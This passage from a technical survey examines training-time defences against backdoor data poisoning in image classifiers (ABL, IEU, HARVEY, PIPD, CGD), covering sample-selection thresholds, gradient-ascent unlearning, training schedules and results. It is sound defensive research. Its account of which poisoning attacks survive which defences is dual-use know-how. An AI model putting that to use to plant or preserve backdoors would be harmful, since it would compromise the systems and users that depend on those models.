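The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so Zhao and Wressnegger replace each 0 in the target with a very small number ε. The rest takes three steps:

1. For the given label y, q is 1 and ln 1 is 0, so this term disappears.
2. Every other class contributes its probability times C, where C = −ln ε.
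3. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p(y|x), so the total is C(1 − p(y|x)).

HARVEY treats a sample as poisoned if its loss, C(1 − p(y|x)), is below C/2. Whatever the value of C, this means flagging every sample whose given label has a probability above 0.5.

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the fixed range is a practical advantage, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no obvious midpoint. But the same cut-off on the cross-entropy scale is ln 2, or about 0.69, and it would select the same samples. Their cross-entropy threshold of 5.0 is too loose. It would flag even images for which the network gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability, since the loss is then only 2.3.

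A third variant in the same experiment uses symmetric cross-entropy, and helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the cut-off. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the ordinary and reverse losses. With the usual weights of 0.1 and 1, a threshold of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.57, close to HARVEY's cut-off.

| Loss and threshold | Flags given-label probabilities above | CA, BadNets | CA, Blend | CA, Dynamic | CA, WaNet |
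|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy, C/2 | 0.50 | 93.34% | 93.37% | 93.11% | 93.56% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, 5.0 | About 0.57 | 90.90% | 93.01% | 92.76% | 89.82% |
| Cross-entropy, 5.0 | About 0.007 | 89.85% | 87.82% | 88.44% | 84.07% |

When the cut-offs are similar, the difference almost disappears under Blend and Dynamic, but a gap of two to four points remains under BadNets and WaNet. Variation between runs may explain some of this gap, because each round's selection becomes training data for the next, so small differences can build up.

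The published values of ε and C/2 are also inconsistent. Zhao and Wressnegger give ε as 10⁻⁵ and C/2 as about 4.6052, but −ln(10⁻⁵) is about 11.51, and half of that is 5.76. The printed threshold fits an ε of 10⁻⁴. If they used 10⁻⁴ throughout, the cut-off is 0.5 as described. If they combined the printed threshold with an ε of 10⁻⁵, it is 0.6. Anyone reproducing HARVEY can avoid the problem by applying the cut-off directly to the probability.

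Whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.6 probably matters little for HARVEY, because its reference model learns the backdoor well and most of the real task badly, so few samples get a probability near the middle. A cut-off of 0.5 wouldn't work with an ordinary, fully trained classifier, which gives most clean training images a probability well above 0.5.

HARVEY's selection also adjusts to the amount of poison. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the ASR stayed below 2% under all four attacks tested, with clean accuracy between 89.56% and 92.13%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, the final ResNet-18 model reached 93.79% accuracy, compared with 93.87% after ordinary training. The rule may not be as harmless for unlearning, because HARVEY deletes the samples it flags rather than unlearning them.

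### Cut-offs that adapt to the data

Some defences let the data determine the cut-off. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, use fixed fractions only to get started. Their method, PIPD, works as follows:

1. Train with LGA and take the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned, and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.
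2. Find the channels inside the network whose activity differs most between these two groups.
3. Add up the activity of those channels for every training sample, which gives a new score.
4. Divide the scores into two groups with the Fisher–Jenks algorithm, which places the boundary where the scores within each group are as similar as possible.
5. Add the new clean group to the old one and repeat steps 2 to 4, for eight rounds in all.

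PIPD found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 samples, with a false positive rate of 0.06%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this gives a precision of about 99%. The defender does not need to know the poisoning rate, but PIPD's threat model assumes they know the dataset contains poison. That assumption matters because an algorithm that divides scores into two groups will do so even when the dataset is clean.

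*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* instead measures how far each sample's loss falls with further training. Late in training, poisoned samples have a high loss because the defence has kept the model from learning the backdoor, but clean images that are hard to learn also have a high loss. To separate them, the defender trains a temporary copy of the model on the whole dataset for one epoch. The loss falls quickly for poisoned samples and slowly for hard clean ones, so the defender adds the samples with the smallest drop to the clean data. The method needs ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean.

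Newer papers choose the cut-off in different ways. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) takes the 20 samples from each class that a deliberately simple model predicts correctly with the highest probability. It then looks for a pixel that the model commonly relies on in those samples, and treats the class as potentially poisoned if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.01. Unlike ABL, this method can leave a clean dataset alone. But with 200 clean classes, a well-calibrated test at that threshold would wrongly flag about two.

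A cut-off can also be a region in two dimensions. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) scores each sample with both the suspect model and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and flags samples whose two scores fall within a certain region. When an attacker randomly varied the position and strength of the SIG trigger, many poisoned samples fell outside this region, but most of those with a strong trigger stayed inside it.

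*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence for models that learn a series of tasks, and still uses a fixed threshold of 0.4 on a gradient-based score. According to the paper, a stricter value excludes poisoned samples the defence could have corrected, while a looser one lets in corrupted samples. The paper illustrates how the score separates samples at a poisoning rate of 10%, but its main experiments use 5%.

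### Setting a cut-off from the scores alone

A defender cannot calculate precision without knowing which samples are poisoned, but can estimate it from the labels. If the attack has a single target class, all the poisoned samples have the same given label, whereas clean samples that score highly by accident should be spread over many classes. The following procedure uses this difference and is a sensible starting point, but it has not been validated.

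1. *Spread out the high scores.* Plot ln(p/(1 − p)) for every sample instead of p. Cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.998 crowd together at the end of an ordinary histogram, but on this scale they lie at about 2.2, 2.9, 4.6 and 6.2.
2. *Draw one histogram for each given label.* Look for a class with a separate group of very high scores, and for a gap between that group and the rest.
3. *Count the selected samples in each class* at several cut-offs. Take the median count as an estimate of the false alarms per class. The surplus of the largest class over the median is then an estimate of the number of poisoned samples, and the surplus divided by the whole selection is an estimate of precision.
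4. *Raise the cut-off* until the estimated precision is high, for example above 90%, as long as the surplus remains large. A defender who plans to delete the samples should choose a lower cut-off, because deletion needs high recall.
5. *Train the scoring model again* with a different random starting point, and keep the samples that both runs select.
6. *Look at some of the selected images,* and do not unlearn anything if no class clearly stands out.

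Li's figures for BadNets show how steps 3 and 4 could work. Suppose the wrongly selected clean images are spread evenly over the ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 10% and a cut-off of 0.95, the defender would see about 250 selected images in each of nine classes and about 5,000 labelled "car", the target class in Li's tests. The surplus of about 4,750 is 65% of the selection, which gives an estimated precision of 65%. At 0.99, the nine classes would have about 25 images each and "car" about 4,660, for an estimated precision of 95%. Raising the cut-off reduces the count by 90% in each of the nine clean classes but by only 7% in the target class, which is also a strong sign that most of the selected "car" images are poisoned.

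At a poisoning rate of 2% and a cut-off of 0.95, the defender would select about 450 samples from each clean class and 1,200 from the target class. The estimated precision would be 14%, so the defender would know not to unlearn this selection.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption of an even spread. Chen, Wu and Zhou note that average losses differ between classes, so an easy class can stand out even in a clean dataset. HARVEY's reference model gives high scores to most clean images of the target class, and the estimate would include all of them as poison. An attack with several target classes would spread its samples across those classes and raise the median. A very small attack could also be hidden by ordinary differences between classes. Trojan and Dynamic can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images, a surplus that would go unnoticed among counts of 250 but might show among counts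 of 25.

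## Unlearning the selected samples

Once the defender has an unlearn set, they usually combine gradient ascent on it with ordinary training on the retained data, which is every sample outside the set. Too much gradient ascent ruins the model.

### The objective and its gradient

In ABL, Li and colleagues train the model to minimise

(average loss on the retained data) − (average loss on the unlearn set).

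Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss on the retained data and raises it on the unlearn set. The effect on a single image follows from the formula for cross-entropy. A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let z_k be the logit of class k, p_k its probability and y the given label.

1. The probabilities are p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), with the sum taken over all classes j.
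2. The loss on the given label is −ln p_y = ln Σ e^(z_j) − z_y.
3. The derivative of this loss with respect to z_k is p_k for every class except the label. For the label it is p_y − 1.

The gradient is therefore the list of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. Ascent adds a multiple of this gradient instead of subtracting it, as ordinary training does. With step size η, each ascent step lowers the label's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other class's logit by η times that class's predicted probability.

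Suppose a model with three classes gives a patched frog, labelled "aeroplane", a 95% probability of being an aeroplane, 4% of being a frog and 1% of being a ship. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each step change the three logits directly, with a step size of 1. The first step lowers the aeroplane logit by 0.05 and raises the frog logit by 0.04 and the ship logit by 0.01. The probability of "aeroplane" then falls only to 94.6%. Repeating the step gives these results:

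| Steps taken | Aeroplane | Frog | Loss on "aeroplane" | Next reduction in the aeroplane logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 6.7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 81.4% | 16.3% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 13 | 52.4% | 44.2% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 10.7% | 86.9% | 2.23 | 0.89 |
| 20 | Below 0.001% | Over 99.9% | 11.79 | 1.00 |

The first ten steps reduce the probability of "aeroplane" by 14 points, and the next five reduce it by 71. The slow start is a drawback because the defender chose these samples for their high probabilities. If the defended model gives a patched image's label a probability of 0.99, the first step lowers that label's logit by only 0.01η. If a clean image got into the unlearn set by mistake and its label has a probability of 0.70, the first step lowers its logit by 30 times as much. The model's predictions on clean images can therefore get worse before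 the backdoor has weakened much, which is another reason to want high precision when selecting samples.

In the example, ascent also raises each of the other logits in proportion to that class's probability, so "frog", the model's second choice, gains the most probability. The defender does not have to supply the correct label. In a real network, however, the logits depend on weights that all images share, so a step taken for one image also changes the predictions for others.

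### Why ascent can ruin the model

By step 15 the model in the example already classifies the image as a frog, but the gradient is almost at its maximum size, so each further step of ascent adds about 2 to the loss. The gradient shrinks in ordinary training as the prediction approaches the label, whereas under ascent it grows towards a fixed size and stays there. Since −ln p has no upper limit, the loss can keep rising.

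Researchers have studied this problem most in language models, where the aim is usually to make a model forget particular texts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calculates that in a simple linear classifier, the gradient on an already forgotten sample stays the same size, so the weights can drift away at a steady speed. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows mathematically that ascent on cross-entropy can make the weights and gradients of a feedforward network grow without bound. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) ran ascent without training on any of the data the model was meant to retain. The loss on that data exploded within tens of steps and the model ended up producing noise, so the paper left plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods.

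The same can happen to an image classifier. Gradient ascent on 500 patched images labelled "aeroplane" can raise their loss by making "aeroplane" less likely for every image, with or without the patch. Training on clean aeroplane images in the retained data counteracts this, because their loss rises as the model stops recognising them, but only if ascent is slow enough for ordinary training to keep up.

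### Keeping ascent under control

The simplest control is a small learning rate, which is the size of each update to the weights. Li and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for unlearning, a thousandth of the rate at which they began training on CIFAR-10. When Li applied ABL to a vision transformer, a different rate was necessary. These are some of the rates tried against BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Unlearning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
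|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 85.64% | 98.37% |
| 0.0000005 | 9.63% | 98.08% |
| 0.000001 | 7.00% | 94.73% |
| 0.000005 | 0% | 84.78% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 10.00% |

The backdoor survives at the lowest of these rates. At a rate about 33 times higher, the model is useless, because its 10% accuracy is no better than giving every image the same label when ten classes are equally common. The range that works also depends on the dataset. A rate of 0.0000005 worked well on CIFAR-10 but left an ASR of 83.84% on GTSRB and reduced clean accuracy to 45.52% on Tiny ImageNet. Li tuned the rate by measuring the ASR, which a real defender can't do.

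A defender can also stop unlearning early. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that researchers typically limit gradient ascent on language models to a few epochs, since longer runs can make a model practically unusable. Another option is to give unlearning less weight than ordinary training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) always uses a smaller step size for the data to be forgotten than for the retained data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* multiplies the unlearning loss by 0.025 and stops if clean accuracy falls below a set level.

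That defence, CGD, also changes the loss itself. Instead of pushing down ln p, where p is the probability of the given label, it pushes down ln(p + ε), where ε is a small constant. The push on the label's logit then becomes

p(1 − p) / (p + ε).

This is almost the same as the 1 − p of ordinary ascent while p is much larger than ε, but it approaches zero once p is much smaller than ε. The paper adds ε for numerical stability, but ε also makes ascent fade on images the model has already unlearned. *BLADE* (2026), a method for language models, avoids the unbounded loss by training the model to be uncertain about the material only up to a set level, which gives the loss a fixed maximum. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) argues for abandoning ascent and reaching the forgetting model through ordinary gradient descent, and reports that this avoids collapse.

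A penalty on changes to the weights is a further option. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, unlearn the poisoned images they have identified by minimising

−loss + β Σ ω_k |change in weight k|,

where β sets the overall strength of the penalty and ω_k makes some weights more expensive to change than others. They set ω_k to the average size of the loss gradient for that weight. As printed, the formula seems to take this average over the poisoned images, which would hold back exactly the weights that unlearning most needs to change. Averaging over clean images would protect the weights that matter for the real task. Their full method lowered the ASR under BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 3.41% to 1.44% compared with their earlier version, but they added two other components at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited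 to unlearning alone.

### IEU's changing rate

In IEU, Li adjusts the unlearning rate automatically. The defended model learns unsuspected images as usual, and whenever enough suspect images have accumulated to fill a batch, it unlearns them. The unlearning rate is the current learning rate times a multiplier that depends on L, the loss on the previous suspect batch:

multiplier = 6 − e^(−(ln N − L/√2)), but never less than 0.2,

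where N is the number of classes. The first suspect batch in each epoch has a multiplier of 1. For ten classes, e^(−ln 10) is one tenth, so the formula simplifies to 6 − e^(L/√2)/10.

| Loss on the previous suspect batch | Equivalent probability of the given label | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 5.90 |
| 2.30 | 10% (chance) | 5.49 |
| 4.00 | 1.8% | 4.31 |
| 5.00 | 0.7% | 2.57 |
| 5.53 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
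| 5.74 or more | 0.3% or less | 0.20 |

The multiplier shrinks as the loss rises, but only late. When the model is only guessing on the suspect images, unlearning still runs at more than five times the learning rate, and the multiplier does not fall below 1 until the label's probability is about 0.4%. Because the multiplier has a minimum of 0.2, ascent never stops completely. The intended formula is somewhat unclear because of where the division sign is placed. If √2 is meant to divide the whole difference ln N − L, the multiplier is exactly 5 at chance level and reaches its minimum at a loss of 4.79.

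The changing rate performed well in most of the tests. Li compared it with constant multipliers on five attacks.

| Multiplier | Average CA, CIFAR-10 | Average CA, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 96.96% | 68.45% |
| Constant, 2 | 91.56% | 65.31% |
| Constant, 4 | 75.87% | 52.77% |
| Changing | 98.09% | 65.97% |

The average ASR was below 1% in every case, so the choice mainly affects the model's accuracy. Li concludes that a constant multiplier does slightly better, but this holds only on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the changing rate gave the highest accuracy. It did so even though it is nearly 6 when the loss is low, and a constant multiplier of only 4 seriously damaged the model. Presumably the loss on suspect batches was high for most of the run, which kept the rate down.

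Because the multiplier depends on a single batch, it can jump from one update to the next. When VGG-11, an older convolutional network, was defended against an attack called Smooth, training became so unstable that the loss was no longer a valid number. Li suggests using a constant multiplier or averaging the loss over several batches.

### Relabelling, fine-tuning and retraining

Li and colleagues compared gradient ascent with ten other ways to use the suspected samples, testing on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. They first selected 20% of the training data, because most of the alternatives fail with less, and then repeated the test with 1%. The table leaves out three alternatives that added noise or softened the labels, all of which also failed with 1%.

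| Method | ASR, 20% selected | ASR, 1% selected |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on the retained data | 11.21% | 100% |
| Fine-tune a model already trained on ImageNet | 12.18% | 100% |
| Relabel the suspects using a model trained on the retained data | 21.26% | 100% |
| Fine-tune only the last layer | 22.33% | 100% |
| Shuffle the suspects' labels | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Give the suspects random labels | 75.12% | 99.92% |
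| Fine-tune all layers | 99.12% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent (ABL) | 3.04% | 3.04% |

The ABL figures are identical in the two comparisons, including a clean accuracy of 86.11%, so both probably come from the usual 1% selection. If so, the alternatives in the first comparison had twenty times as many suspected samples as ABL. Retraining still came fairly close to ABL, with an ASR of 11.21% and a clean accuracy of 86.02%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model reduced the ASR almost as far, but its clean accuracy was only 75.10%.

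When 1% of the images are selected, the alternatives fail because most of the poisoned images are still in the retained data, as Li and colleagues also suggest. Even if all 500 selected images are poisoned, 4,500 patched images remain, or 9% of the original dataset. A model retrained on the other 49,500 images learns the backdoor again.

Relabelling has a similar problem. If the 500 suspects get random labels, about 50 of them are still labelled "aeroplane", and so are the 4,500 patched images that the defender missed. That leaves 91% of the patched images labelled "aeroplane", so the model still learns to associate the patch with that class. Shuffling is even weaker if, as described, it exchanges labels within the selected group, because it changes nothing when every suspect is labelled "aeroplane".

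Ascent doesn't depend on a majority in this way, because its loss on the suspects can keep growing until it outweighs the small losses on the patched images that remain. But it only teaches the model what not to predict, so CGD adds a third component, which trains the model to match CLIP's predictions on the suspect images. In tests on several kinds of attack, ascent alone left an average ASR of 93.8%. Combining it with ordinary training on the retained data reduced this to 53.5%, and all three components together reduced it to 0.1%. Ordinary training with CLIP's predictions but no ascent left 13.5%, so ascent did help. The low weight that CGD gives ascent may partly explain its poor result when used alone.

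### How much of the poison is enough

A defender will rarely find all the poisoned samples, so the most important practical question about unlearning is what share of them the unlearn set must contain. Li and colleagues always unlearned 1% of CIFAR-10, even as they raised the poisoning rate as high as 70%.

| Poisoning rate | Largest share of the poison in the unlearn set | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
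|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3.01% | 3.16% | 8.58% | 13.36% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 2% | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

The last four columns give the ASR after ABL. Against BadNets, unlearning 500 of 35,000 poisoned images worked nearly as well as unlearning all the poisoned images in a much smaller attack. ABL largely failed against Blend and Dynamic at a poisoning rate of 70%. Models trained on heavily poisoned data also classify clean images poorly. At a poisoning rate of 50%, clean accuracy was between 61.32% and 70.52% after ABL, and only about two to five points higher without a defence.

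One possible explanation, which is an inference, is that the objective averages the loss over each set separately, so the 500 suspects count as much as the 49,500 retained images. At a 10% poisoning rate, patched images make up 9% of the retained data, so their pull towards the backdoor has only about a tenth of the weight of the ascent. At 50% it has half the weight, and at 70% it has 70%. The ascent still outweighs the pull, but progress is slower, and 20 epochs at a low learning rate may not be long enough. A network that has seen more poisoned images may also predict them with even higher probability, which would make the slow start slower. The description of ABL's settings doesn't make clear whether the final stage used the retained data at all, and if it used only the 500 suspects, there was no opposing pull.

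Li tested partial selection in IEU by building unlearn sets from images known to be poisoned, with 10% of the data poisoned. The two attacks in the table are ISSBA and Smooth, whose trigger has no sharp edges. The unlearn sets in the first three rows contain only poisoned images, and the set in the last row contains all the poisoned images plus an equal number of clean ones.

| Share of the poison in the unlearn set | ISSBA, CIFAR-10: ASR / CA | Smooth, CIFAR-10: ASR / CA | ISSBA, Tiny ImageNet: ASR / CA |
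|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% / 98.31% | 95.32% / 98.24% | 57.84% / 64.94% |
| 50% | 0% / 96.94% | 0.06% / 97.00% | 0% / 22.50% |
| 100% | 0% / 98.23% | 0.94% / 98.24% | 0.16% / 46.97% |
| 100%, plus as many clean images | 0% / 98.16% | 0.11% / 97.90% | 0.05% / 16.37% |

Unlearning half the poison was enough in these cases, but a tenth was not. However, for all six combinations of dataset and attack that Li tested, clean accuracy was lower with half the poison in the unlearn set than with any other all-poison selection, probably because the model was learning and unlearning the same patch in roughly equal amounts. A related experiment supports this explanation: when Li let the model keep learning the suspect images while also unlearning them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BadNets fell from 98.19% to 81.49%.

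IEU needs the defender to find a larger share of the poison than ABL does, perhaps because the model keeps learning the missed images throughout the run. If the defender has found a tenth of the poison, the model learns the backdoor from 4,500 images and unlearns it from 500 in each epoch. ABL lets the model learn the backdoor first, then concentrates the gradient ascent in a separate stage.

Li's own results are more directly comparable, because the ABL tests on the same vision transformer also used 1% unlearn sets containing only poisoned samples.

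| Dataset and attack | ASR, IEU with a tenth of the poison | ASR, ABL with a tenth of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 10.09% | 9.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Smooth | 95.32% | 9.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 57.84% | 0.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Smooth | 93.51% | 0.03% |

ABL did at least as well in all six cases and far better in three, which suggests the arrangement of learning and unlearning matters a good deal. The two CIFAR-10 results for BadNets may even represent complete removal. A tenth of the test images belong to the target class, and if Li counted them, a model without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%. Results for I-BAU, another defence in the same study, are consistent with this. Its ASR ended between 9.98% and 10.28% on three CIFAR-10 attacks and near 0.5% on two Tiny ImageNet attacks, where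 the target class is 0.5% of the images.

ABL's schedule still doesn't always remove the backdoor. It left six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ASR above 90%, including one version of BadNets, although every image it unlearned was poisoned. Li had chosen the learning rate using a different version of BadNets, so the rate may have been unsuitable, ABL may have unlearned too small a share of the poisoned images, or both. Li's results may also differ from Li and colleagues' because Li fine-tuned a transformer already trained on other images, whereas Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

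*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* tested ABL more recently and also found clear successes and clear failures. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned for most attacks, ABL reduced the ASR of six attacks to 5.2% or less but left the other five above 81%. One of the five was Dynamic, at 83.0%, compared with 18.46% in the original experiments. For two of the five, the failure more likely comes from selection than from unlearning. Those attacks change only the labels, and the paper finds that the suspect model gives such samples a high loss, so ABL would select few of them.

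## Putting the steps together in a training run

A defender can arrange learning, selection and unlearning in different orders. In ABL, the model learns the whole dataset and unlearns the suspected samples at the end. IEU alternates learning and unlearning throughout. HARVEY uses unlearning only to find the poisoned samples and then trains a new model without them.

### ABL: learn first, unlearn last

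Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs:

1. *Epochs 1 to 20.* Train on the whole dataset with local gradient ascent (LGA), which stops the loss on clean samples from settling near zero. The learning rate is 0.1.
2. *End of epoch 20.* Rank all the samples by loss and put the lowest 1% in the unlearn set.
3. *Epochs 21 to 80.* Train on all the data, including the suspects, to recover clean accuracy. Only in this stage, vary the images by cropping them, flipping them and blanking out small squares.
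4. *Epochs 81 to 100.* Unlearn the suspects by gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.0001.

This schedule comes from the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has only two stages, with LGA up to epoch 20 and the unlearning objective for the remaining 80 epochs. Anyone who follows the formula alone would run gradient ascent for four times as long and skip the recovery stage. Under the appendix schedule, the model has 60 more epochs to learn the backdoor before unlearning begins.

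Two later papers, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* and one by Zhao and Wressnegger, give yet another account of the third stage, in which the model trains on the data without the suspects. The difference hardly matters at a poisoning rate of 10%, because at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stay in the data either way. At a rate of 1%, a perfect selection would contain all the poisoned images, and if it were left out, the model would train for 60 epochs without any triggered images.

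Li and colleagues recommend switching from LGA to the next stage once the average training loss has levelled off, which a defender can see without knowing the trigger. They also tried four fixed switching points on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned:

| Switch after epoch | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Trojan | ASR, Blend | ASR, Dynamic | Average CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12% | 5.04% | 16.34% | 25.33% | 84.69% |
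| 20 | 3.04% | 3.66% | 16.23% | 18.46% | 85.74% |
| 30 | 3.22% | 3.81% | 19.87% | 20.56% | 85.48% |
| 40 | 4.05% | 4.96% | 18.78% | 19.15% | 83.60% |

Switching at epoch 20 works best overall, but only by a small margin. An early switch works best against BadNets and worst against Dynamic, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has little reason to tune this setting. Switching at epoch 40 lowers clean accuracy by about two points, perhaps because LGA holds back the learning of clean images for longer.

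### IEU: alternate learning and unlearning

IEU is a defence for fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on other images learns a new task. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Li used this procedure:

1. Train the one-layer scoring model on the untrusted data for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002, and then freeze its weights.
2. Start fine-tuning the main vision transformer for ten epochs. Its learning rate starts at 0.00002 and falls gradually to 0.000001.
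3. Score each batch of images with the scoring model before the main model learns from it. An image whose maximum class probability exceeds 0.95 is a suspect.
4. Let the main model learn the other images as usual, and put the suspects in a queue.
5. Whenever the queue holds a full batch, unlearn that batch by gradient ascent, at a rate that depends on the loss on the previous suspect batch.
6. Empty the queue at the start of each epoch and repeat steps 3 to 5.

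For GTSRB, Li trained the scoring model for only five epochs, at five times the learning rate, and raised the cut-off to 0.998.

The amount of unlearning grows with the number of images the scoring model flags. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, it flagged about 7,260 of the 50,000 images. If learning and unlearning batches are the same size, the main model makes one unlearning update for about every seven learning updates. With more poison in the data, the queue would fill faster and unlearning would happen more often.

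The main model must not learn the suspects while it is unlearning them. Li prevents this with *logit masking*. The training program calculates the loss on each image from

combined logits = m × (main model's logits) + (1 − m) × (scoring model's logits),

where m is 1 for an ordinary image and 0 for a suspect. For a suspect, the loss therefore depends only on the scoring model. Since changing the main model's weights wouldn't change that loss, the image has no effect on the learning update. It affects the main model only later, when its batch comes up for unlearning.

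Without masking, clean accuracy fell sharply:

| Dataset and attack | CA with masking | CA without masking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BATT | 98.23% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-10, Smooth | 97.77% | 64.06% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BATT | 64.15% | 56.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 66.35% | 28.85% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 40.60% | 11.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Smooth | 66.03% | 26.49% |

The ASR on Tiny ImageNet stayed at 0.36% or lower without masking, so masking protects the model's accuracy and isn't what removes the backdoor.

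A small overlap between learning and unlearning seems harmless. In another CIFAR-10 test, Li added random noise to the scores used to choose which images to unlearn, but not to those used to choose which images to mask. Some images then went through both learning and unlearning, and others through neither. Even with the strongest noise, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points across four attacks, and the ASR stayed below 1%.

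### HARVEY: find the poison, then start again

HARVEY uses its reference model, the one trained towards the backdoor, only to sort the data:

1. *Selection.* Pick the first suspects with an ordinary model, then refine the selection with the reference model over 20 rounds of learning and unlearning. Zhao and Wressnegger multiply the unlearning loss by 0.01 to keep the rounds stable.
2. *Second split.* Score the final suspects with a saved copy of the reference model from the first round, and return those with a high loss to the clean data.
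3. *Final training.* Discard the remaining suspects and the reference model. Train a new model on the clean data for 100 epochs with the ordinary loss, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and reducing it tenfold at epochs 50, 75 and 90.

Like ABL, HARVEY searches for poisoned samples using unaltered images and augments the images only in the final training. Gradient ascent changes only the reference model, so it does not harm the model the defender keeps.

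Without the second split, the new model would have few clean aeroplane images to learn from. It could misclassify most of the 1,000 aeroplanes in the test set, which alone would lower clean accuracy by up to ten points.

Clean accuracy fell when Zhao and Wressnegger made this split with the reference model from the ninth round instead of the one from the first, because the later model already had a low loss on clean images of the target class. A defender therefore has to save the first reference model, even though it is worse at finding poison in the dataset as a whole.

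The selection stabilizes from about the tenth round. A γ of 0.02 in the LGA stage made it less reliable under the Dynamic and WaNet attacks, and a multiplier of 0.015 or more on the unlearning loss worsened either the selection or the final accuracy. The number of learning epochs per round mattered less.

### Main results

The percentages below are averages over all the attacks in each test. The last column gives the average clean accuracy of models trained on the same poisoned data without a defence.

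| Defence and tester | Dataset and network | Attacks | ASR | CA | CA, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 10 | 7.69% | 84.76% | 83.55% |
| | GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 5 | 7.27% | 95.25% | 96.80% |
| | ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 4 | 6.00% | 86.87% | 85.53% |
| IEU, Li | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 11 | 0.17% | 97.23% | 97.43% |
| | GTSRB, vision transformer | 11 | 12.01% | 84.93% | 95.20% |
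| | Tiny ImageNet, vision transformer | 11 | 1.02% | 64.26% | 66.04% |
| HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 6 | 1.19% | 88.91% | 89.64% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6 | 0.85% | 93.56% | 93.73% |
| | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 6 | 0.00% | 96.57% | 97.25% |
| | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 6 | 0.11% | 57.08% | 57.02% |

The accuracies depend heavily on the network, so the difference between the last two columns is more informative than the accuracies themselves. On two datasets, ABL's models were more accurate than the undefended ones. The improvement probably comes from cropping and flipping the images rather than from unlearning, since ABL's recovery stage used both and Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without either.

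"Anti-Backdoor Learning: Training Clean Models on Poisoned Data" also compares ABL with three methods that repair a model after training. The best of these on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation, left an average attack success rate of 20.40% and a clean accuracy of 80.37%, although it was given 5% of the clean training data and ABL was given none.

IEU's average results are excellent on CIFAR-10 and good on Tiny ImageNet, but clearly worse on GTSRB. One attack, ISSBA, accounts for most of the 12.01% average ASR on GTSRB, and the average over the other ten attacks is 3.21%. Accuracy falls under more of the attacks, probably because the scoring model learns the clean traffic signs too easily.

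The repair method I-BAU did better than IEU in the same GTSRB tests, with an ASR of 8.13% and a clean accuracy of 93.57%, but it had access to 5,000 clean images from the test set. Its accuracy was above 99% under seven of the attacks, higher than any undefended model's, so its result may be inflated if Li also measured accuracy on those images.

IEU also works on other networks, though somewhat less effectively. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 5% on all five vision transformers tested. The ASR ranged from 0.35% to 7.22% on ResNet-18 and from 3.19% to 11.63% on VGG-11.

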